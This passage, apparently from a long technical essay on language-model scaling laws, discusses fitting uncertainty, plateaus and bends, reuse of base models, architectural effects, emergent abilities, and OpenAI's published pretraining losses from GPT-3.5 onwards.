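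Some of that spread comes from poor fitting, because the usual procedure left errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. But even close fits can give very different estimates. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, whose compute estimates differed 75-fold.

A high floor with a steep slope can look much like a low floor with a gentle slope over the range that researchers can afford to test. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a comparison of methods for scaling analysis, confirms that the five-constant formula can match the losses without recovering the constants that generated them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that an error in the slope distorts a forecast more the further it extends beyond the pilot runs, and that having to estimate the floor as well makes this worse. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a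 Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) applied the formula to Hoffmann's data, the formula fitted the full set well, but its predictions of large runs from small ones got worse as the gap in compute widened.

Scaling laws are useful for planning the next run because short extrapolations often succeed, but they are a poor guide to the floor, the lowest loss that scaling can reach. A new model whose loss is higher than one fitted curve predicts has not necessarily hit a plateau, because another curve that fits the earlier runs equally well may have predicted that loss. The higher loss suggests a plateau only if it exceeds the predictions of every curve that fits well. Near the floor, the formula also stops helping to decide how to divide compute between model size and training data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute, the penalties for limited size and limited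 data both become negligible, and every division works about equally well.

### How scaling laws bend

A scaling law describes one recipe under one set of conditions. If a condition changes as models grow, the curve bends.

The most familiar cause of a plateau is running out of new text. Hoffmann's formula assumes that every token is new. Suppose a developer had only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and enlarged the network anyway. If training on the same text again did not improve the model, the data penalty would stay at 0.163, and by the published constants no network, however large, could reach a loss below about 1.85. Loss would level off well above the floor because of the lack of new text, not because of the architecture.

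A model still learns something when it trains on the same text a second time. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a law in 2023 in which repeated tokens count for less than new ones, according to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026). But repetition leads to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere, and this can affect larger networks more.

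Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this damage with looping, which passes the text through the same block of layers several times to add computation without adding parameters. They trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. When they increased the number of loops as compute grew, the looped models needed 2.2 times less compute to match the best loss of a carefully tuned standard transformer. So the level at which a shortage of data stops progress depends partly on the network's design, at least on a data set this small.

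Other bends have less obvious causes. Kaplan's team found a lump in their loss curve where the best network went from one layer to two, and left the one-layer models out of the fit. Hoffmann's team fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results separately and got three different forecasts. Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, also note that the fitted law depends on the range of compute and on which training curves are included. Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula, the broken neural scaling law, which joins several power laws with smooth bends. It can describe a bend in the data, but that doesn't mean it can predict one beyond them.

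Suppose the reducible loss at first falls as compute to the power −0.15, then slows to −0.05 after a bend at compute C₁. One formula that does this is

L − E = K · C^(−0.15) · (1 + C/C₁)^0.10

where K is a constant. Well below the bend, the last factor is almost exactly 1.

| Compute of the run | Reducible loss, compared with a straight-line forecast |
|---|---|
| C₁/1,000 | 0.01% higher |
| C₁/10 | 1% higher |
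| C₁ | 7% higher |
| 10 × C₁ | 27% higher |
| 100 × C₁ | 59% higher |

If the reducible loss is about 0.25, a run at a tenth of C₁ would be off by 0.0025. Kaplan's team estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting point. On that estimate, a researcher would need hundreds of repeated runs to detect the difference, and even a single run at C₁ would not stand out. A sudden bend would be even harder to foresee from small runs. For example, if every small run has enough fresh text, they can't show what happens when text runs short.

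Researchers can still prepare for a slowdown in scaling, but only for causes they think of in advance. For example, they can limit the training data of small models and measure the effect of repeating it, as Muennighoff's team did.

Kaplan's team tried to predict where their scaling laws would fail. Under their rule for dividing compute, training data grew so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss predicted from data. The two curves crossed at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. The team concluded that the laws must break at or before that point, and conjectured that transformers might reach their best performance there.

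Chinchilla used about two-thirds of that compute, and GPT-4 used more than 20 times as much, with a lower loss than its predecessor. The contradiction came largely from how Kaplan's team planned to divide compute between model size and data, not from a limit of transformers. If data grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann's team recommended, loss under Kaplan's data law falls as compute to the power −0.048. That almost matches the −0.050 of the compute law, so the two curves hardly converge.

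### Further training of models that have already had a lot

Developers often save money by continuing to train an old base model instead of starting again. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, used more than 450 training runs to study how well this works. They trained base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on general web text, then trained them further on code or mathematics. In other runs, they enlarged the trained network by copying or widening its layers, then continued training on the same web text.

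Their law for the loss after both stages is

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage and D₂ the number in the second. A longer first stage gives the second a better start, through the factor D₁^(−α₁). It also weakens the exponent on D₂, so later tokens help less. Take α₂ = 0.4 and α₃ = 0.01 as an illustration. After a first stage of 10 billion tokens, multiplying the second-stage data by ten removes 32% of the reducible loss. After a first stage of a trillion tokens, it removes only 25%.

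Liew and Kato also compared enlarged models with a 1-billion-parameter one trained from scratch. The enlarged models were ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook them as training went on. Their formula predicts that a lightly trained base should eventually beat a heavily trained one. They looked for this crossover in a very small model, using up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the differences were too small to distinguish from random noise.

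If the effect holds for today's much larger models, a company that keeps extending one old base model could see its gains fade while a new model trained from scratch would still improve. Observers could easily mistake the fading for evidence that pretraining itself had peaked. Comparing the old base with a fresh one on the same new data would show whether the limit was the old base or pretraining itself.

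### Does changing the architecture change the slope?

Researchers who propose a new design usually compare it with a standard transformer at equal compute. Loss can be written as a function of compute C, L = E + K · C^(−γ), where E is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows. A design that lowers K gives a gain equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale. With γ = 0.15, for instance, cutting the reducible loss, K · C^(−γ), by 5% is equivalent to using about 1.4 times the compute. A design that raises γ makes loss fall faster with compute, so its advantage grows as models get larger. No architecture can lower E if it really is the randomness in the text.

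Most improvements appear to shift the scaling curve without changing its shape. For example, the optimizer Muon makes training about 40% more compute-efficient across scales than its widely used predecessor AdamW, according to work that Chen's team cites. A gain like this delays the point at which the next model is too expensive to train.

In the same experiments, Kaplan's team found that the width and depth of a transformer mattered little but that the switch from LSTMs to transformers mattered a good deal. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. When the team trained both on the same data and compared them at equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs did as well on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones. The transformers' loss also fell faster as the models grew.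 Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that some algorithmic gains depend on scale.

State-space models raise a similar issue because their memory is also fixed in size. Hybrids combine them with layers that can access earlier tokens. A fair test of a hybrid would check both its average loss and its predictions late in long passages, where the LSTMs failed.

When two designs have different scaling exponents, the one that is better at large scale can lose every small test. For example, a hypothetical architecture that starts with 5% more reducible loss than a transformer, but has an exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.15, would overtake the transformer only after compute had grown about 130-fold. Tay and colleagues reported in 2022 that rankings of architectures change with scale. Chen's team warns of the reverse problem, that techniques that help small models can stop helping large ones. A win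 or loss at one small size is therefore weak evidence about which design is better at large scale.

Mixture-of-experts models probably change the slope of the scaling curve. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so a model can have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Early results from Clark and colleagues suggested that the benefit shrinks as models grow. Hoffmann's team pointed out that these results may understate the benefit, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens. Krajewski and colleagues later predicted an advantage over ordinary transformers that grows with the training budget. Chen's team also cites a 2026 result in which a looped mixture-of-experts model gained more at larger scales, but outsiders cannot easily check this result because the developers used private data and a private architecture.

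Chen and colleagues claim that a simpler change gives a steeper slope. They started with a shallow transformer and added layers partway through training, reasoning that networks learn simple patterns first and need depth later. To keep the comparison fair, they tuned the size, data and training settings separately for each design. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match the growing model at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Part of the gain came from a small operation that rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds an early representation of the input back in. On its own, this operation improved compute efficiency 1.25-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

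The largest model, with 7.4 billion parameters, used eight times the compute of any run used to fit the curve, and its result matched the curve's prediction. It also matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a collection of benchmarks with about 20 times less compute. Most of that reduction must come from other improvements since 2020, because the design outperformed a standard transformer at the same budget by a factor of only 1.8.

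The team projects a 2.7-fold advantage in compute efficiency at 10²⁵ FLOP by extending the trend more than 8,000-fold beyond its largest run. Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves disagreeing by a factor of 14 or more in extrapolations of only 300-fold. Some errors may cancel when two designs are compared on the same data, but the evidence for a steeper slope is good only over the range that the team tested. If the projection is right, the better design would save a little under two-thirds of the compute for a very large run, which is a modest gain.

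The boldest case against size comes from small recursive models, which repeatedly apply a small network to its own output. Chen's team reports that such models have matched the leading systems of their time on some reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters and far less training compute. One from 2026, HRM-Text, has 1 billion parameters and cost about $1,500 to train, yet competes with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on reasoning benchmarks. But its developers trained it on pairs of instructions and responses instead of raw text, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from the recursion. These results show impressive efficiency on selected tasks but don't establish how quickly broad text prediction improves with scale.

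The evidence for looping in ordinary pretraining is mixed. One 2026 comparison found lower loss than in a standard transformer with the same parameters and data. Another, which used the best model size and amount of data for each budget, found that more looping made results worse at equal depth. In Chen's own experiments, sharing weights between passes did not by itself improve the slope.

### What equal loss leaves untested

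Two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things. Saunshi and colleagues, cited by Chen's team, compared looped models with ordinary transformers that pass text through the same number of layers. The looped models did about as well on reasoning tasks and much worse on tasks that depend on memorised facts. Average loss on ordinary text combines both kinds of ability, so a lab that chose between the two designs on loss alone might pick the one with more knowledge over the one that uses fewer parameters to reason. Similarly, Tay and colleagues found in 2021 that deep, narrow models did better on later tasks than other models with similar pretraining loss.

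Within one architecture, models with lower loss on their training text also seem to have lower loss on other kinds of text. Kaplan's team trained models only on web pages and tested them on books and Wikipedia as well. Loss on books and Wikipedia was somewhat higher, but it fell almost in parallel with loss on web pages. This is evidence of breadth, but only in predicting text. On the MMLU exam questions, Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of 57 subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

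These experiments provide even less evidence about learning efficiency, the other main idea of general intelligence, because they measure how well a finished network predicts text. A design could be average on this measure but much better at learning an unfamiliar job from a few days of experience, the ability Sutton thinks language models lack. To test for this, researchers would have to train two designs to the same loss, give both the same post-training, then compare how much practice each needs on tasks its training data did not cover.

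## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Developers can often predict the next model's loss, but they want to know what the model will be able to do. As Michaud's theory implies, a new ability may barely lower the average loss. A model's probability of producing the correct answer is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that answer. If ℓ falls from 2.3 to 0.1, the probability rises from 10% to 90%. But if such answers make up only one token in 10,000 of the evaluation text, the average loss falls by just 0.0002. So developers could not tell, even from a perfect forecast of average loss, when the model will learn the task.

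### Abilities that seemed to have a threshold

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered published results from five model families: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In a typical case, scores stay near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rise well above it. For the tasks below, the models saw at most a few examples in the prompt and were not trained on the task itself.

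| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

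Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than asking for an immediate answer only when the model had been trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved much larger ones.

These thresholds depend on how developers train the model. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and his co-authors suggest better training data as one possible reason. Researchers also soon got smaller models to follow instructions.

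### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets credit for a 50-step task only when every step is right. If errors are independent, as in LeCun's argument about long outputs, the model's chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the power of 50.

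| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95.1% |

On a task that requires 50 correct steps, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds only 4.5 correct steps on average, but it raises the success rate from about 0.5% to about 60%. Small tests exaggerate this jump. If a researcher gives 100 such tasks to the model with 90% accuracy per step, there is a 60% chance that it completes none of them and appears to lack the ability entirely.

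Schaeffer's team tested this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped at the largest size when they required the whole answer to be right, but performance improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model was above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions.

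All-or-nothing scoring explains why accuracy stays flat for so long better than why it then climbs so fast. To go from 90% to 99% accuracy per step, a model must cut its loss on those steps about tenfold. If that loss fell only as fast as reducible loss on general text does under Hoffmann's constants, the climb would take about six million times as much compute. The published jumps took far less compute, so loss on some skills must fall much faster than average loss, and the scoring rule does not explain why.

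### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

One reply to Schaeffer's team is that the measure that matters in practice may itself be all-or-nothing, as *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out. A model that gets 45 of 50 steps right is of little use unless someone can find and fix the other five. For a user who cannot, the change from 0.5% to 60% in whole-task success is real, even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model. All-or-nothing scores are therefore often more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, though smooth scores are more useful for forecasting.

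Some jumps also remain under smoother measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. They also trained 28 smaller models with different amounts of data. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. OpenAI's Pachocki has similarly claimed that abilities appeared in the company's models at particular losses.

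Du's team checked the exam questions with two continuous measures and found the same turn near 2.2. The measures were the probability the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. The Brier score was already improving before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. This may also weaken Schaeffer's result that LaMDA's jumps disappeared when his team switched to the Brier score.

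### How much depends on chance

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so a jump between two sizes could be partly luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small transformers on addition 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The training problems used numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test problems used 40-digit numbers.

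At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size might see either a jump or steady progress, depending on the seed. The split remained when the team replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of loss.

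Zhao's team found that highly successful runs first appeared when a network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. An ability can therefore be learnable at a scale well below the one at which it usually appears.

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU exam questions, with 80 resets for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around 25% or better. Since guessing gives 25%, the split mostly separated models that had learned to answer in the required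 format from those that had not. This result is good evidence that chance affects when a jump appears, but weak evidence about whether knowledge or reasoning arrives suddenly.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia, a family of open research models, at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens it had to attend to for the task, and the timing differed between runs.

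If a detectable internal change precedes an ability, developers could watch for it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports predicting when an ability would appear in individual runs of small models. To test for false alarms, Howe also built 33 runs in which the model could not acquire the ability. In one artificial language, the simplest warning sign raised a false alarm in all ten of these blocked runs, but a stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism raised none. Public models cannot yet be used to confirm forecasts for individual runs, because every set of Pythia models that Howe examined gained the ability after the same number of tokens.

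### How well researchers can predict task scores

Snell's team tried to predict emergence before any model showed it. They described a model's score as

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. The score stays at B until loss falls below the threshold E, and then rises at a rate set by A. The team found that fine-tuning a model on a task raises E, so that weaker models begin to show the ability. More fine-tuning data raises it further. By measuring E with different amounts of data, they could extend the trend back to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt.

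They tested the method with OpenLLaMA models on four benchmarks, including exam questions and mathematical word problems. All the predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss, and many were much closer. In some cases, the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. An error of 0.1 can still be significant, since by Hoffmann's published constants, ten times the compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by less than that. They also chose benchmarks on which larger models were already known to succeed, so the results do not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

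Sudden emergence is only one reason task scores can be hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable trend with loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, for example, larger models did worse, scores went up and down, or there was too much noise to see a trend.

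The choice of evaluation text also affected how training data sets compared. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one data set looked better than another when the team measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The 39% figure comes from a single set of experiments and may not apply to today's largest models, but it shows that a smooth loss curve does not guarantee a smooth curve for any particular task.

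Poor training settings may account for some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations at each size, they could see no scaling law, but with 256 they could estimate one accurately. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

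The 2026 experiments measured loss. They relied on the assumption, based on earlier work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. If that is right, researchers can compare designs by loss without waiting for particular abilities to appear.

### Why particular abilities are not general intelligence

The scaling hypothesis predicts that new abilities will keep appearing, and many have. But each of these studies measured particular tasks, and Wei's examples appeared at scales more than 100 times apart in compute, with no single point at which the models became generally capable. This fits Michaud's theory that models learn many separate skills at different times.

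The shared threshold that Du's team found is better evidence of something general, because exam questions and word problems seem to require different skills. However, the four task sets covered only these two kinds of task, each in English and Chinese, and the word problems were the same in both languages. Du's team suggests that these four sets may have been harder than the other eight.

An ability that seems new can also be an old one that the prompt brought out, as janus's experiments suggested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends checking for this by comparing a model's performance with examples, with instructions alone and with neither. The benefit from written-out reasoning is more relevant to general intelligence, because one technique helps with many kinds of problem. Even so, Wei's team found dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which the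 largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM did no better than chance. None of this shows that models learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, which is what Chollet asks for.

### What a flat score implies about the next model

A score that stays flat as models grow can still rise with more scale, as happened on the Word in Context test. GPT-3 could not beat chance on it when given a single example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read the text on both sides of a word. Chinchilla, trained with somewhat more compute, also failed. PaLM then succeeded with about five times Chinchilla's compute and without the proposed change of architecture.

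A score no better than random guessing is little help in predicting whether the next model will gain an ability, because the current model could score this way whether the ability was about to appear or never would. Suppose a developer thinks the next model has a 30% probability of gaining the ability. If the current model would score at the level of guessing in either case, its score gives no reason to change that estimate.

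A more sensitive test could change the 30% estimate that the ability is about to appear. Suppose fine-tuning the current model would produce some improvement in 80% of cases where the ability is about to appear, but in only 20% of cases where it is not. If fine-tuning produces no improvement, the estimate should fall from 30% to about 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a developer should look for signs of progress that the main score would miss.

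For a score at chance, continued flatness becomes more likely if:

- the probability of the correct answer, or of each correct step, is also flat on a test large enough to detect small gains;
- fine-tuning on increasing amounts of relevant data does not help;
- several well-tuned training runs with different seeds all fail;
- the models cover a wide range of loss.

A real trend between loss and test scores can be hidden when the models compared have similar losses. In their reanalysis, Lourie, Hu and Cho found no trend in scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, in one group of models, but a clear trend in another group whose losses varied more.

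A known cause, such as training data that never require the skill, would strengthen the case. A score may also be flat because it is already near the test's maximum, in which case it doesn't show how the model would do on harder tasks.

When a score levels off between chance and the maximum, the model may have learned all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, so the developer should check the hard questions separately. If the model's probabilities for the correct answers to those questions are rising, the overall score may soon start to climb again.

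Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated a limit, defined as the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded after post-training. On four benchmarks, limits estimated from older models also fitted newer ones well. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the old limit at the same pretraining compute. A developer could reasonably expect a stable limit to last a little longer, but the mathematics limit evidently reflected the training methods of the time. Base models' scores were even less reliable, since models with more compute often scored lower than models with less.

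Even with all of these checks, a developer cannot predict very far ahead. The fine-tuning method has worked with up to a fourfold gap in compute, far less than the roughly seventyfold gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A developer whose model showed no improvement on any of the checks would have good reason to expect little from a training run a few times larger, but much less reason to rule out a new ability in a model a full generation later.

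## What developers' pretraining records show

Developers measure the loss of every base model they train but rarely publish it. OpenAI has now published these measurements for roughly 2023 to 2025, when many people suspected that pretraining had reached a plateau. Readers can use them to check whether pretraining had plateaued at OpenAI.

### How the suspicion arose

In late 2024, more than a year and a half after GPT-4 came out, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported that the leading developers kept releasing smaller models that did surprisingly well, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better than the previous best. Anthropic, for example, released the mid-sized version of Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and promised a small and a large version by the end of the year. It released the small one but never the large one, Claude 3.5 Opus.

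At about the same time, news reports described disappointing gains from Orion, a large new model at OpenAI. The company released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and the older, smaller o1 scored 142.5, according to IT之家. But o1 had been through heavy reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. GPT-4o, which also lacked it, scored ten points below GPT-4.5.

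Expectations were also too high. By Ord's figures, each full generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. Outsiders generally think GPT-4.5 took about ten times as much as GPT-4. Gains depend on the factor by which compute grows, so a tenfold increase is only a little over half of a seventyfold step (log 10 / log 70 ≈ 0.54). Even if the scaling laws held perfectly, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

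GPT-5, released in August 2025, seemed to confirm the retreat. Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than its predecessor, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch could not give exact numbers. It attributed the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training, using a smaller model, and thought that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the drop.

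Limited computing capacity also gave developers a reason to wait. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers, which left only about half for training and experiments. Epoch's Josh You calculated that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he thought unrealistic. A release every three years might be feasible, with capacity growing about fivefold a year, but then a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute was not due until 2026. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people were declaring pretraining over before the data centres meant to provide that much compute had been built.

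### What OpenAI disclosed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. It measured them all on the same snapshot of its own code, which it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

OpenAI had been testing its models on private code for some time. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how the GPT-4.5 team relied on loss on internal text, including the company's main code repository, rather than on public benchmarks, because models trained on much of the internet had often already seen the questions or close variants. OpenAI's staff therefore had a direct measure of whether GPT-4.5 was a better predictor, while outsiders had to judge it by test scores and first impressions.

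The table gives several of OpenAI's values. Those for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from a comparison by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that IT之家 reported. The last value in the table comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Released | Loss of its base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
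| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | late 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | – | about 0.76 | 2.14 |

At the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore took more than a year to return to the loss GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 was a huge improvement on GPT-5.2, and that an unreleased internal model was better still.

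### Why the loss stayed flat

The flat stretch includes fewer pretraining runs than it seems to. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which we would expect if OpenAI built all three on the same base model or slightly updated versions of it. Some outside observers suspect that GPT-5 also used an updated version of GPT-4o's base. If OpenAI did keep reusing one network, the similar losses across these products don't show what a larger network would have achieved.

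Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Kaplan disclosed that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, although their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. In this period both companies improved their products mainly after pretraining.

GPT-4.5 is the only model in the flat stretch that was clearly bigger, and its loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. Hoffmann's formula gives a rough estimate of the drop to expect from the extra compute. GPT-4 used about 35 times Chinchilla's compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, the formula predicts a drop of 0.042 with the published constants and 0.028 with those of Besiroglu's team, and the actual drop lies between these predictions.

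This agreement could be a coincidence. Hoffmann's constants describe DeepMind's collection of text, while OpenAI measured its loss on code. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two more years of research, so better training methods may have made up for a smaller gain from compute. Still, the comparison shows that GPT-4.5's modest improvement can be explained without a breakdown in the scaling laws, which predict that a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by a few hundredths.

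The later models provide stronger evidence against a plateau. At least one reached a loss of 0.76 on this text. Unless the measurement was wrong, the irreducible loss must be below that, and GPT-4 and its immediate successors, with losses near 0.90, were well above it.

### What changed in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. They found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the earlier rate averages a sharp drop with a long, nearly flat stretch. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within months of each other, and then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years apart. Leaving out GPT-3.5 would make the acceleration look far greater than sevenfold. The acceleration in early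 2026 is therefore better established than its size.

According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the 2026 drop mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automating research. He also says AI systems contributed meaningfully to designing the latest models. OpenAI has not said how much of the improvement came from each.

The figures suggest that compute was not the whole cause of the fall in loss from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76. A supposed tenfold increase in compute between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.034. The later fall, 0.116, was about 3.4 times as large. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by the same amount, a fall that large would take about 2,600 times GPT-4.5's compute. Even at the fivefold annual growth that You considers feasible, compute would have grown only about 17-fold between GPT-4.5's release and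 OpenAI's disclosure.

On these numbers, better methods and data would have to account for the remaining factor of about 150. By comparison, the growing network that Chen's team tested, one of the more promising design changes, needed only 1.8 times less compute than a standard transformer in the largest direct comparison. OpenAI may have combined many such improvements or found a few much bigger ones. Alternatively, the losses may not be fully comparable, in which case the factor of 150 is too high.

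If most of the gain came from compute, the 2026 models support the view that scaling up the same recipe keeps working. If most of it came from research, they show that predicting text is still a productive way to train a model but that the recipe had to change, which would be closer to the weak form of the scaling hypothesis.

### Could the measurement have produced the pattern?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and it could have happened in several ways.

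A tokenizer splits text into tokens. OpenAI used one called cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k for GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this change. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the total loss is divided by a smaller number. The average then rises even if the model predicts the code equally well.

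A small correction would make a considerable difference. Suppose that o200k splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, that OpenAI did not correct for this, and that later models kept the same tokenizer. GPT-4's loss would then be about 0.96 instead of 0.91 when measured in the new tokens.

| | Losses taken as published | With a 5% correction to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o | about 0.01 | about 0.05 |
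| Fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | about 0.03 | about 0.08 |
| Compute needed to go from GPT-4.5 to 0.76, at the GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 rate of return | about 2,600 times | about 26 times |

With the correction, there was no plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the growth in compute alone could explain most of the 2026 fall. The 5% is an illustration, and the true figure for code could be close to zero. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the loss per character, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer divides the text.

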